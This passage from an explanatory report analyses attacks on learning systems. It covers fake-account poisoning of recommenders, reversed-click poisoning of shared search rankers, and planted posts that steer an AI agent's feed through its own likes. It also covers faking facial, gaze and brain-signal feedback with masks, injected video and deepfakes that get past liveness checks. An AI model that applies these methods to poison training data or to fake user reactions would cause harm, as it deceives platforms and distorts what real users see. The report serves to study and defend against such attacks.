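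Mao and colleagues tested this on three recommenders and four public datasets. In a set of Amazon book reviews with 21,965 users, the attacker could see the data of half the users. Ten fake accounts, equal to 0.1% of that half, put the target book in the top 20 for 1.14% of the intended audience. Five accounts (0.05%) did so for 0.38%. Nobody in that audience saw the book without an attack, or with an earlier fake-profile attack that used the same number of accounts.

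However, the audience was small and consisted of readers with similar tastes. All the percentages for this test are whole multiples of 1 in 1,050, which suggests an audience of about 1,050 and results of 12 people and 4. When the researchers aimed at a random third of all users, the shares fell to 0.40% and 0.01%. On MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, the lower rate meant a single fake account. Its gain of about 0.4 percentage points was smaller than the difference between two measurements of the same recommender with no attack. So a handful of accounts can give an unknown item some exposure among people with similar tastes, but these results don't show that 0.05% of accounts can make an item widely seen.

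Even so, the idea of a trigger seems sound. When Mao and colleagues used a cruder rule, picking a trigger item that already ranked unusually high with the audience, ten accounts still reached 0.53% of that audience.

### Attacking a model the attacker cannot see

Profiles tuned on a stand-in model may exploit quirks that the real model doesn't share. Xie and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a third level to the optimisation:

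$$\min_{R^f}\;\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\epsilon}\; L_{\text{atk}}\big(\hat R^r(\theta^*+\Delta)\big)$$

After training the stand-in model, the attacker shifts its parameters by a small, bounded amount in the direction that weakens the attack most, then chooses fake profiles that still work on the shifted model. Profiles that work despite the worst small shift are more likely to work on a different model. This reasoning assumes that the real model's parameters are close to the stand-in's, which an outsider can't check.

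The researchers tested the method on three public datasets and five recommenders at a poisoning rate of 1%. In each run they promoted five randomly chosen items and counted the users who saw at least one of them in their top 20 recommendations. The results below are for MovieLens, with 6,014 users and 60 fake accounts, averaged over ten runs. The existing attack is RevAdv, a well-known method.

| Recommender | No attack | Existing attack | With the worst-case step |
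|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (same type as the stand-in) | 6.1% | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| BPR | 2.9% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| LightGCN | 4.2% | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| SGL | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| SimGCL | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

On LightGCN, which treats users and items as a network of links, the extra step raised the gain from 0.7 to about 2.2 percentage points, or about 135 more people for 60 fake accounts. Keeping a recommender's design secret therefore gives a company limited protection. However, the attacker in these tests saw all the real users' data, which is more than most outsiders could collect.

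The attack has much less effect in a large catalogue. MovieLens has 3,232 films, while the largest dataset, from Amazon, has 91,599 books and 52,643 users. In the Amazon dataset, fake accounts equal to 1% of users would number about 526, and even the strongest version of the attack raised exposure by only 0.04 to 0.09 percentage points, or roughly 20 to 50 people. The attack also adds more exposure for popular items than for unpopular ones. On MovieLens, the attack with the worst-case step raised exposure on LightGCN from 8.1% to 13.3% of users for popular films and from 0.5% to 0.9% for unpopular ones, although the increase for unpopular films was proportionally larger.

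### Reversed clicks in search

Search engines can learn from clicks too, by moving results up when people click on them. In some research designs, each user's device trains its own copy of the ranking model and shares only the changes, so that searches and clicks stay private. This privacy also makes fake clicks harder to catch, because nobody else can inspect the clicks behind an update.

Wang and Zuccon (2023), in *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods*, simulated attackers who click mostly on bad search results. Human assessors had graded each result from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (perfect). An ideal honest user clicks on results with probabilities of 0%, 20%, 40%, 80% and 100%, from the lowest grade to the highest. The attacker reverses these probabilities, so the attacker's device sends the others a model trained to prefer bad results.

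The damage grew with the share of attackers and depended on how honest users clicked. If they clicked precisely, the ranking held up until a large share of participants were attackers. The ranking got significantly worse with 20% attackers when honest users stopped at the first adequate result or clicked on many things, including irrelevant ones. Noisy honest clicks evidently do less to outweigh false ones. There were only ten participants, though. Wang and Zuccon had in mind a few institutions, such as hospitals, sharing a search tool, and explicitly excluded web-scale networks.

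Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues repeated the attack in a simulated network of 100 devices with no central server (*Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems*, 2026). Each device sent its model to seven others after every search. They measured quality on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the top ten results are in the ideal order. With 20 attackers and no defence, honest users' quality fell from 0.42 to 0.09 after 30,000 searches. Users who shared nothing and learned only from their own clicks did better, reaching 0.33. When each device first checked incoming models against its own user's past clicks, quality reached 0.40.

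These attackers wanted to ruin the ranking for everyone, and they made up a fifth of the network, 400 times the lowest rate in the book experiment. Almost no one could control a fifth of the accounts on a large service, but a new network with a few hundred members and free registration is much more vulnerable.

### Real users amplify the fakes

A fake vote can also change how real people vote. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) measured this on a live news site where readers vote on each other's comments. They gave randomly chosen comments a false first vote, up or down, and left others alone. They needed an experiment because ordinary voting records can't separate the effect of early votes from the quality of the comment, since a comment with many early upvotes may simply be good.

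The experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. After a false upvote, the next reader was 32% more likely to upvote the comment, and final ratings were 25% higher on average. False downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but even more readers corrected them, so the two effects cancelled out. The herding appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT or general news.

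The false vote might have affected later voting by changing readers' minds or by attracting a different kind of voter. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team followed the same users over time and found little sign that different kinds of people were voting. False votes did bring in more voters overall, but at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. The sociologist Duncan Watts, who was not involved, praised the experiment but wondered whether the site's readers were unusually positive to begin with.

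A later experiment on Reddit suggests that the details vary from site to site. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) had a program cast random votes on new posts and comments between September 2013 and January 2014. The table shows the change in the average final score compared with untouched posts or comments, excluding the researchers' own vote.

| One random vote | Posts | Comments |
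|---|---|---|
| Up | +11.0% | no clear rise |
| Down | −5.2% | −37.4% |

Here, Reddit readers followed downvotes with more downvotes instead of correcting them. An earlier report on the same posts, *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), found that a downvote did not lower a post's chance of reaching a very high score, while an upvote raised it. A few very popular posts dominate averages on Reddit, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than the exact percentages.

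Ranking may explain part of the difference. Reddit shows high-scoring posts to more people, whereas the site in the 2013 experiment, as Glenski and Weninger describe it, ordered comments only by time. A false upvote on Reddit can therefore both influence readers and bring in more of them. Fake engagement can similarly lead a recommender that learns from engagement to show an item to more people. Periodic checks by the program confirmed that Reddit was still counting its votes.

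Genuine votes that follow a fake one are hard to clean out of training data. Even if a platform deletes the fake vote, the people who joined in afterwards are real, so a bot filter will pass their votes and a model can go on learning from them.

### When the user is an AI agent

Some people now let AI agents run their social media accounts, and an agent's likes shape its feed just as a person's do. In *The Like Trap*, Xing, He and Li (2026) tested whether an attacker could exploit this by planting posts. The attacker doesn't need fake engagement, because the likes come from the agent itself.

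Their simulated platform scored each post *p* by its similarity to the user's profile *u* and favoured posts that resembled the last five the agent had liked:

$$\text{score}(p) = \text{sim}(p,u)\times\big(1 + \text{average similarity of } p \text{ to recent likes}\big)$$

Suppose an ordinary post matches the profile at 0.8 and a planted one at 0.7. Before the agent has liked anything, the ordinary post ranks higher. Now suppose the agent has liked several earlier planted posts. The new planted post's similarity to those posts is 0.95, and the ordinary post's is 0.6. The planted post then ranks higher, scoring 0.7 × (1 + 0.95) = 1.37 against 0.8 × (1 + 0.6) = 1.28 for the ordinary one.

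The attack therefore works in stages. The first planted posts fit the profile closely, and each later stage moves a little further from it while staying close to the stage before. The posts can drift only so far, because the boost at most doubles a planted post's score, and only when the post is identical to the recent likes. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, if the ordinary posts competing for a place match the profile at σ, the planted post must match it at σ/(2 − σ²) or better. For σ = 0.8, that is about 0.59.

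Xing and colleagues tested the attack on 50 user profiles and six AI models, with 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 planted ones for each user. In each of 400 rounds, the agent saw ten posts drawn from the 100 with the highest scores. Posts from the last stage first filled half the feed after an average of about 180 to 250 rounds, depending on the model. Between 48 and 68 of the planted posts became candidates only because of the agent's earlier likes. The planted posts did not have to be unusually attractive, since the attack worked even on GPT-5.4-nano, which liked them about as often as ordinary posts. A test with OpenClaw, a publicly available agent, gave similar results.

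The simulation made the attack easier. Planted posts made up 9% of all posts on the platform, no other users were competing for attention, and the recommender ignored a post's age and popularity. The attacker also wrote all 200 posts for one person whose profile they knew. On a busy platform, reaching one account this way would take a lot of effort, though it might be worthwhile if many agents had similar profiles or the account belonged to someone important.

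### From public datasets to real platforms

Most of these experiments don't test whether an attack would get past a platform's defenses. The researchers add fake rows to a public dataset, retrain a model and count who would see the target, with no fraud team checking the accounts and no filter discarding their activity before training. Mao and colleagues say their results are not direct evidence about large commercial platforms, where an attacker would also have to register accounts, behave consistently over time and get past detectors of bots and fake profiles. A commercial recommender may also combine several models and signals, so a change in one score might not change what users see.

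Fixed datasets can also understate the danger. The real users in a ten-year-old set of film ratings can't react to a new recommendation, so the experiments leave out the herding that false upvotes caused on live sites. An item that reaches 12 extra people may stop there, or those people may like it and help it reach more.

Some evidence comes from live services. In their review of earlier work, Mao and colleagues list attacks that researchers carried out on YouTube, Google, Amazon, eBay and Yelp. Those attacks predate today's recommenders and fraud filters, so they show that such manipulation has been possible, but not how well it would work now.

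Romania's 2024 presidential election is the best-known case in which officials blamed a real-world outcome on manipulation of a recommender. Călin Georgescu, a far-right, pro-Russian independent, came first in the first round on November 24 with 22.9% of the vote, after a campaign that relied heavily on TikTok. On December 4, the president declassified intelligence documents that described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on December 6, two days before the runoff. It cited campaign money from undeclared sources and opaque use of digital technology in breach of electoral law. Later that month, the European Commission opened a formal investigation of TikTok, partly over whether coordinated or automated accounts could exploit its recommender.

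The court's ruling settles the legal status of the election, and the documents support the view that someone organised part of Georgescu's apparent popularity. Neither shows how much the accounts changed TikTok's recommendations, or how many votes resulted. Undeclared money can also be used to pay real people to make and share videos, which spreads a message without fake accounts. Many Romanians were angry about corruption and the economy, so genuine viewers may well have watched and shared the videos on their own. To separate these causes, TikTok or a regulator with access to its logs would have to recalculate the recommendations without the suspect accounts and compare them with what people actually saw.

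## How faces, gaze and brain signals become rewards

When someone presses a like button, the system records that they approved and what they approved of. To train a model on a smile instead, software has to detect the smile in a video, infer whether it means approval and identify what caused it. Researchers have built systems that do this with faces, eye movements, mouse movements and brain activity. Errors at each step weaken the signal from honest users, so a clear fake can influence the model more than a real reaction.

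### From a camera to a reward

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, showed 17 people a simple game in which a computer-controlled taxi drives around a grid. The taxi gains 6 points for picking up a passenger, loses 1 for hitting a roadblock and loses 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care, but nobody asked them to teach it anything. The system turned their faces into rewards in five steps:

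1. A camera films the viewer at 30 frames a second. It misses anything outside the picture, including whatever else in the room may have made the viewer smile.
2. Software reduces each frame to a list of numbers describing the head's position and the movements of facial muscles. It then merges neighbouring frames by keeping the highest value of each number, which loses the order and duration of very brief expressions.
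3. A decoder, in this case a neural network, estimates how likely it is that the viewer has just seen a gain of 6, a loss of 1 or a loss of 5. It cannot see the reason for an expression, and a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration.
4. The system matches the reaction to an event. People often react late, or early if they see something coming, so the decoder looks at a stretch of video that starts before the event and ends after it. If two events happen close together, their reactions can blur.
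5. The taxi updates its estimate of what each kind of object is worth and changes its route accordingly.

The last step uses Bayes' rule. If *m* is one way of assigning the three rewards to the three kinds of object, *q* is what happened and *x* is the viewer's reaction, then

$$P(m\mid q,x)\;\propto\;P(q\mid x,m)\,P(m)$$

An assignment becomes more likely if it fits the reaction. Suppose all assignments are equally likely at first, and each time the taxi reaches a red object, the decoder estimates a 50% chance of a gain, 30% of a small loss and 20% of a large loss. The probability that red objects are passengers rises from 33% to 50% after one reaction, 66% after two and 78% after three. If the errors are independent, weak evidence adds up in this way whether the viewer's reactions are real or faked.

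These faces gave only weak evidence of the objects' value. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the objects disguised and tried to rank the objects by value. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1, they averaged 0.21, and only one did clearly better than guessing. The trained decoder also beat guessing on episodes it had not seen before. In a live test with ten new viewers, the taxi beat random driving, an easy baseline, in nine sessions.

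### Misleading smiles and posed ones

An earlier experiment, *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018), used smiles to improve Sketch RNN, a drawing program that produces each sketch from a list of 128 numbers. The researchers recorded the faces of 28 people looking at 334 sketches. They then trained one network to predict the reaction from the 128 numbers and another to adjust the numbers so that the predicted reaction improved. New viewers preferred the adjusted sketches in 2,843 comparisons and the originals in 1,770.

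This worked even though many smiles had little to do with the sketches. Some people smiled at the idea of an AI that draws or at their own face in the webcam picture, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. People also tended to look sadder as they saw more sketches during a session.

In a much larger experiment (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020, *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*), 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum were asked to train a character in a Super Mario-style game by pressing keys for good and bad moves. The software used TAMER, a method for learning from a human trainer's approval. Cameras filmed the visitors, and the researchers later measured how often a decoder could correctly predict from two seconds of video which kind of key each person had pressed.

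| What visitors experienced | Keypresses the decoder identified correctly |
|---|---|
| No special instructions | 66% |
| Told that their expressions would also train the character | 70% |
| Competed with family or friends on a scoreboard | 73% |
| Both | 78% |

Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. Visitors exaggerated their expressions if they believed the expressions mattered, which made their faces easier to read.

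In the museum, only the keypresses trained the character. Li and colleagues later repeated the training on the recorded sessions, using the decoder's guesses in place of the keypresses. When the decoder was 66% to 73% accurate, the character did little better than with random feedback. At 78% accuracy, the character scored about 10, compared with about 20 when the decoder made no mistakes. This simulation was easier than real use because the decoder only had to judge faces at moments when the visitor had pressed a key.

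A short calculation shows how decoding errors favour someone who fakes a reaction. Suppose a system counts each "liked" as +1 and each "disliked" as −1, and the decoder is right with probability *a*. An honest viewer who likes something then adds, on average,

$$a\times 1 + (1-a)\times(-1) = 2a-1$$

If the decoder reads honest reactions with 66% accuracy, each one contributes 0.32 on average, because correct readings count as 1 and incorrect ones as −1. At the 70% accuracy measured for exaggerated expressions, the average is 0.40. If an attacker has learned to make a face that the decoder always reads as intended, each fake counts as 1, or about as much as three honest reactions read at 66% accuracy. These figures assume that the decoder errs equally often in both directions and that the system simply adds up the results.

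Cui and colleagues warned that people who know a system adapts to their reactions might change their behaviour to manipulate it, which could harm others if, for example, the system controls a robot in a busy hospital.

In a conversation, it is harder to tell what a smile refers to, since the chatbot may have said several things. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation with Local Implicit Multimodal Feedback* (2024) found that rewarding each turn directly from the listener's facial reactions did significantly worse than dividing one rating of the whole conversation among the turns. The paper's method combines the two, using facial reactions to help divide the rating.

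*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward Decomposition* (2025) uses a language model to divide a conversation's overall rating among its turns, based on the transcript and written descriptions of the user's pitch, gaze and expression. People rated the resulting chatbot's conversations higher than those of chatbots trained with earlier methods. In designs like these, a fake smile might move credit from one turn to another, but an attacker trying to make a bad conversation look good would probably also have to fake the overall rating.

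### Mouse movements and webcam gaze

Recording mouse movements requires no special equipment, and an ordinary webcam can estimate where someone is looking. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* collected 1,336 question-answering tasks from 59 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker picked a topic from Wikipedia, asked a chatbot at least three questions about it and judged the answers. In 695 of the tasks, two chatbots answered side by side and the worker chose the better answer. About ten times a second, the website recorded the position of the mouse and the point on the screen where the worker seemed to be looking.

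The researchers used these traces to calculate features such as how long each worker spent on an answer and how far down they read. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines many simple decision trees, to predict which answer the worker preferred. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 55% for a model given only the question and the two answers. The 64% is probably a little high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using the same comparisons they later tested the model on. Without that selection, the accuracy was 61%.

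They next used the predictions to train eight small language models with DPO, which makes preferred answers more likely. Another AI model, GPT-4.1 mini, graded the models' answers to 300 new questions before and after this training, on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Source of the preferences | Correct predictions | Average gain after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Mouse, gaze and text length | 64% | 0.19 |
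| Mouse and text length | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze and text length | 61% | 0.11 |
| The workers' own choices | not applicable | 0.11 |

Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05 points. Mouse data helped more than gaze data on both measures. Adding gaze to the mouse data slightly improved the predictions but made the trained models worse, and the researchers suspect that the models learned from noise in the gaze data. The paper's headline claim, that implicit feedback nearly tripled the improvement from DPO, compares the gain of 0.35 without gaze data to the text-only gain of 0.12. With both signals, the gain was 0.19, which is not clearly different from the text-only result.

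Oddly, predicted preferences trained better models than the workers' real choices did. The researchers attribute this to the predictions' confidence levels, which let training give more weight to the clearest cases, whereas the workers' choices all counted equally. That can't be the whole explanation, because the text and gaze predictions also came with confidence levels and did no better than the workers' choices. The result needs repeating on larger models.

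Mouse movements may also be less informative in ordinary use. The instructions encouraged workers to move the mouse to where they were looking, which most people don't do. Part of the signal came from scrolling, since readers had to move the mouse into a long answer's text box to read the rest. On short answers, the predictions relied much more on gaze.

Better equipment might make gaze more useful. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used a laboratory eye tracker to record 24 people choosing between chatbot answers, and found that they read the answers they preferred differently from the ones they rejected. The weak results from webcam gaze may therefore be due more to the equipment than to gaze itself.

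#### Noise from honest people

The mouse-and-gaze researchers recruited experienced workers and required the webcam gaze tracker to reach at least 70% accuracy for each person. They still had to discard data. They set minimum levels for how much of a worker's gaze fell inside the answer boxes and how much of the text the worker actually viewed. Of the 83 workers who took part, 39 fell below at least one of these thresholds. After also checking the summaries that workers had written of their conversations, the researchers removed 24 people and 9.4% of the tasks, so at least 15 of the flagged workers stayed in. (The paper gives 1,336 tasks both for all 83 workers and for the remaining 59, so it is unclear whether that number includes the discarded ones.)

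A filter that flags 47% of experienced, paid workers cannot be used to reject everyone it flags, because poor cameras, careless work and unusual reading habits can all push a real person below a threshold. Reading patterns varied widely even within the final data. Some people read steadily to the end, some kept going back, and some barely read the answer. A bot that scrolls down once and moves on would not stand out, and the synthetic mouse traces that fooled published bot detectors were more lifelike than that simple scroll.

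### Brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked ten volunteers wearing 64-electrode caps to judge AI-generated images as satisfactory or not. The best decoder identified their verdicts correctly 81% of the time.

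Two features of the experiment probably helped the decoder. Volunteers judged each image twice, and the researchers dropped inconsistent answers, so the decoder only had to recognise firm opinions. It also examined two seconds of brain activity ending 0.3 seconds before the volunteer pressed a button to answer. A product that relied on brain signals alone would have no button press to mark which two seconds to examine.

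When the system's decoder detects dissatisfaction, a language model rewrites the prompt and the image model generates a new picture. The system does not train the image model, so a false reading would affect one person's picture but not the model that everyone else uses.

#### Training a robot on perceived errors

Brain signals have served as training rewards for simulated robots. When people see something go wrong, their brains produce a characteristic response called an error-related potential. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used a decoder to estimate the probability *p* that a brain recording contained this response, and turned it into a reward:

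$$r = 1-p$$

A movement that the decoder rated 90% likely to be an error received a reward of 0.1, and one rated 10% likely received 0.9. The system combined this reward with ordinary rewards for success and penalties for collisions. The task was to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting other objects.

Late in training, the simulated arm succeeded in 39% of attempts when it learned from brain signals, 54% when it learned from a hand-designed reward, and none when it learned only from successes and collisions. The spread in results was 39 percentage points for the brain signals and 45 for the hand-designed reward. If these are standard deviations, many runs must have almost always failed and many others almost always succeeded. The decoder was right 70% to 90% of the time for most people, but only slightly better than chance for some.

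The researchers replayed EEG recordings of 12 people who had watched a different robot make errors, so nobody watched the simulated arm itself. The experiment shows that an arm can learn from noisy signals of this kind, but not that a live viewer would supply them at the right moments. *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training* describes another simulation, in which only three participants gave feedback with their own brain signals and three others used a keyboard.

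A follow-up by Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, changed the reward to 0.5 − *p*, so that a reading of 50%, which carries no information, adds nothing. The researchers then varied the reward's weight. Success rose from 22% without brain signals to 37% at a weight of 0.3, then fell to 14% at 0.5. The spreads were again between 32 and 45 percentage points, so the exact order of the weights is uncertain. The researchers think that high weights amplify the decoder's errors and make the arm too cautious. In the earlier experiment, however, the highest weight tested, 0.7, gave the best results. The best weight seems to depend on the task and the formula, so a developer would have to find it by trial.

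#### Talking to an AI while wearing electrodes

A decoder that works in a controlled task may fail in conversation. Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) tested this with four participants in *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*. To train a decoder for agreement, they had two people watch a cursor jump around a grid and silently judge whether each jump brought it closer to a target. The decoder told good jumps from bad ones 67% of the time for one person and 64% for the other.

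The same two people then talked with an AI that completed sentences in expected or unexpected ways. In one sentence, someone tasted mold in their soup. The decoder's output rose and fell throughout the conversation, with no clear response to the words that should have affected it. The output also fluctuated when the researchers ran the decoder continuously on the cursor recordings used to train it. The decoder had been trained to classify short stretches of brain activity right after a known event, and a conversation has no such markers. Disagreeing with a cursor's direction may also be a different mental process from finding a word surprising.

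A decoder for mental effort transferred somewhat better. The researchers trained it on data from two other people doing arithmetic, then used it during a spelling contest run by an AI. As the words got harder, the estimated effort rose clearly for one participant. For the other, it rose and then fell, possibly because that person had given up.

### Distance from commercial products

None of these studies reports a commercial model trained on people's faces, gaze or brain signals. A company could train one without publishing it, but the published systems are still prototypes, most of them tested on a few dozen people or fewer. The museum experiment had hundreds of participants, but none of them trained the character live with their face. Two other EEG studies, *Decoding user satisfaction during reading of pre-defined question–answer pairs* and Gherman and Zander's *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*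 (2025), measured reactions to text and treat adapting chatbots to such signals as a later step.

There is some commercial interest in this work. Five of the six researchers behind the spoken-dialogue experiment list an affiliation with a company called Auryal, and Zander is affiliated with another, Zander Laboratories. But the equipment is a serious obstacle, because the experiment used 64 electrodes with conductive gel, and few people would put up with that to rate a chatbot.

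Most laptops and phones have cameras, but a website has to ask permission to use one. Mouse movements are the easiest of these signals to collect, since a website can record them on any computer with a mouse. They also gave the best training results in the only one of these studies that compared them with gaze. But they are among the easiest signals to fake, because a bot can generate them without a camera or a face.

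## Faking faces, voices and brain signals

A smile or a pleased tone of voice starts with a person and passes through a camera or microphone, the device's software, and an emotion decoder (a program that labels a recording as, say, pleased or displeased) before it becomes a reward. Someone can interfere at any of these stages to fake the reaction. They can pay a person to act, or hold a mask, photo or screen up to a working camera, which security engineers call a presentation attack. They can also feed the software false video in place of the camera's picture, which is called video injection, or make small changes to a recording that cause the decoder to misread it. Different checks guard against these attacks, so a product that stops every mask may still accept injected video.

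| Attack | What it needs | What limits its scale | Which check it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | A person and a camera | Wages and working hours | Only checks on whether the behaviour is plausible |
| Presentation attack | A printout, screen or mask | Someone has to handle the object | Liveness detection |
| Video injection | Control of the device's software, and suitable footage | Computing power and the supply of accounts | Injection detection and deepfake detection |
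| Misleading the decoder | Access to the signal and some knowledge of the decoder | Very little, if one change works on many recordings | The decoder's own resistance |

### Why a reaction is easier to fake than an identity

To get into someone else's bank account with a face scan, a thief has to look like the account's owner, and face-comparison software is good at rejecting people who don't. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had 16 such systems compare selfies with identity documents. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, 63% of the systems rejected random impostors more than 99.99% of the time. Impostors from the same demographic group as their victim succeeded ten times as often, but on those systems that would still be less than one attempt in 1,000.

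An emotion decoder makes no such comparison. It accepts any face with a clear expression, so an attacker can choose whichever face works best. The main obstacle left is liveness detection, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera now. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, an article on a later round of DHS tests, reports that this technology is "far worse than matching". Even a perfect liveness test wouldn't stop a paid actor, because the actor is a living person in front of the camera.

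An identity thief can also use a photo of the victim, in which case face matching offers little protection. But the thief has to find a good photo of one particular person and animate it. Someone faking reactions can reuse the same face until the platform notices it on several accounts. The platform could look for repeats by comparing faces across accounts, but it would then have to store face data on everyone who gives feedback.

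Actors may even be easier for a decoder to read than sincere users, because developers often train decoders on acted emotions. *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models* (Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras, 2024) used three collections of emotional speech in English, German and Italian, all performed by actors. In such collections, each actor typically speaks the same sentences in several emotions, and the recordings are cleaner and less realistic than everyday speech. A decoder trained on them learns what performed joy sounds like, which may not resemble a customer's mild satisfaction. Exaggerated faces had a similar advantage in the museum experiment.

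Acting is expensive, though. Someone who reacts to a new answer every 30 seconds produces 120 reactions an hour. At a wage of $12 an hour, each reaction costs 10 cents, more than 30 times what the NATO researchers paid per fake like or view.

### Masks, photos and screens

Liveness tests are either passive or active. Passive tests check an image or video that the app has already taken for signs of a fake, such as the flatness of paper or the glare of a screen. Active tests require the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head. Both kinds can mistakenly accept an attack or reject a real person, and making a test stricter usually reduces the first error but increases the second.

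In its first round of liveness tests, DHS recruited 660 people and carried out more than 1,200 presentation attacks on six active and 15 passive systems. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2% of attacks using screens or printouts, but the worst missed 88%, Biometric Update reports. The median active system accepted real users 85% of the time, and the worst only 41%. People aged 46 and over ran into errors 20% of the time, compared with 9% for younger adults. The median passive system made no such errors.

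The second round covered six active and 12 passive systems. Eight of the passive systems met DHS's minimum standard for accepting real users, but only one met the minimum for stopping attacks, and just two others came close. Of the six active systems, three met the standard for stopping attacks and two the standard for accepting real users. DHS kept the participants anonymous, but some companies identified their own entries. These are three of the best results:

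| System | Real users rejected | Attacks missed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | under 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia (active) | 4.8% | 3.3% | 23 seconds |
| An active system that DHS did not name | about 6% | 0% | within DHS's goal |

Passive tests are more practical for feedback, because a chatbot can't ask someone to turn their head each time it measures their reaction to an answer without interrupting that reaction. But 11 of the 12 passive systems missed too many attacks. A single check at login doesn't solve the problem either. A person can pass it honestly and replace the video afterwards, so the test has to cover the same seconds of video that the decoder uses.

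At a miss rate of 1.7%, an attacker would need about 59 attempts, on average, for each fake that gets through. Faking hundreds of reactions by hand would take a lot of work. However, the rate is an average, and some attacks work better than others. A mask that fools a system once will probably fool it again, and an attacker who finds such a mask can stop using the others.

#### Bad lighting

Users react to videos and chatbots outside controlled laboratory conditions. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) measured how well passive liveness tests work when conditions get worse. In the study, 634 paid volunteers took selfies with three models of phone. The researchers ran the pictures through nine commercial systems, which the vendors had set to reject about 1% of real people, and counted a system as good enough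 if it rejected fewer than 3% of them on every phone.

Seven of the nine systems passed in office lighting with a staff member guiding the volunteers. Four passed when an app took the picture without help from staff, and only one passed in near darkness. Howard and colleagues used a statistical model of all the results to estimate that a typical system would reject 1.4% of real people in the office setting, 2.8% with the automatic app and 5.4% in low light. In low light, one system rejected 66% of the people who used an iPhone 14 but 4% of those who used a Samsung Galaxy S22. The experiment included no attacks, so it doesn't show whether poor lighting also makes fakes harder to catch.

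Suppose 10,000 people react to a chatbot's answers and 100 of them fake their faces with masks or screens. A test as accurate as Paravision's would catch about 98 of the fakes and discard up to 50 honest reactions. If the same test rejected 5.4% of real people, it would discard about 535 honest reactions, more than five for each fake it caught.

Losing 535 reactions would matter even to a developer with plenty of feedback, because the losses wouldn't be random. People who use the product at night or own certain phones would lose more of their feedback than others, and an active test would also exclude more older people. The model would then learn mainly from people who pass the liveness test most easily.

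### Deepfakes in place of the camera

With video injection, an attacker doesn't need a physical mask. The attacker's device sends the app a prepared video as if it came from the camera. The video could be a recording of a real person smiling, but a deepfake lets the attacker put any expression on any face.

Most software of this kind separates how a face looks from how it moves. It takes the appearance from a picture of one person, the target, and the movement from a video of another, the driver. A common version works in four steps:

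1. The software locates matching points on both faces, such as the corners of the mouth and the edges of the eyelids.
2. It measures how far each point moves in the driver's video.
3. It moves the target's points by the same amounts, adjusted for the size of the face.
4. A neural network draws the target's face in its new position and fills in whatever the original picture didn't show, such as teeth.

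If *k* is the position of one point, the third step is

$$k_{\text{new}}(t) = k_{\text{target}} + \big(k_{\text{driver}}(t)-k_{\text{driver}}(0)\big)$$

where *t* is the time since the start of the driver's video. If the corners of the driver's mouth rise by 12 pixels, the corners of the target's mouth do too. Some newer programs replace the points with numerical codes learned from large numbers of videos, but they also keep appearance and movement apart.

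One recorded smile can therefore appear on thousands of faces. But the transfer loses any movement that the points or codes don't capture, and the network may invent something in its place. The decoder in the taxi experiment worked from measurements of individual facial muscles, so a deepfake that convinces a person could still give such a decoder a weak or misleading reading.

#### How detectors recognise a deepfake

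Deepfake detectors look for traces left by the faking process, such as a visible border around the face, lighting that doesn't match the room, flicker between frames, or lips that don't fit the sound. Attackers can improve their software to remove these traces, so researchers have also looked for signs of life that a forger might not think to imitate, such as a pulse. Each heartbeat changes the amount of blood in the skin, which changes the skin's colour too slightly to see but enough for software to measure in a good video.

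In 2025, Clemens Seibold, Peter Eisert and colleagues in Berlin found that high-quality deepfakes can show a heartbeat. It comes from the driver, the person whose expressions the fake face copies, because slight changes in the driver's skin colour carry over into the new video too. A detector that only checks for a pulse will therefore accept some deepfakes. The pattern of blood flow across the face may still reveal a fake, but it is harder to measure, especially in compressed webcam video.

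Detectors also tend to do worse outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a benchmark by Nuria Chandra and colleagues, consists of deepfakes that circulated online in 2024. Openly available detectors performed much worse on these than on older academic test sets. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of human forensic analysts. The clips were mostly meant to deceive people. Someone faking feedback has an easier task, since nobody may ever watch the video.

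#### Tests of injection detection

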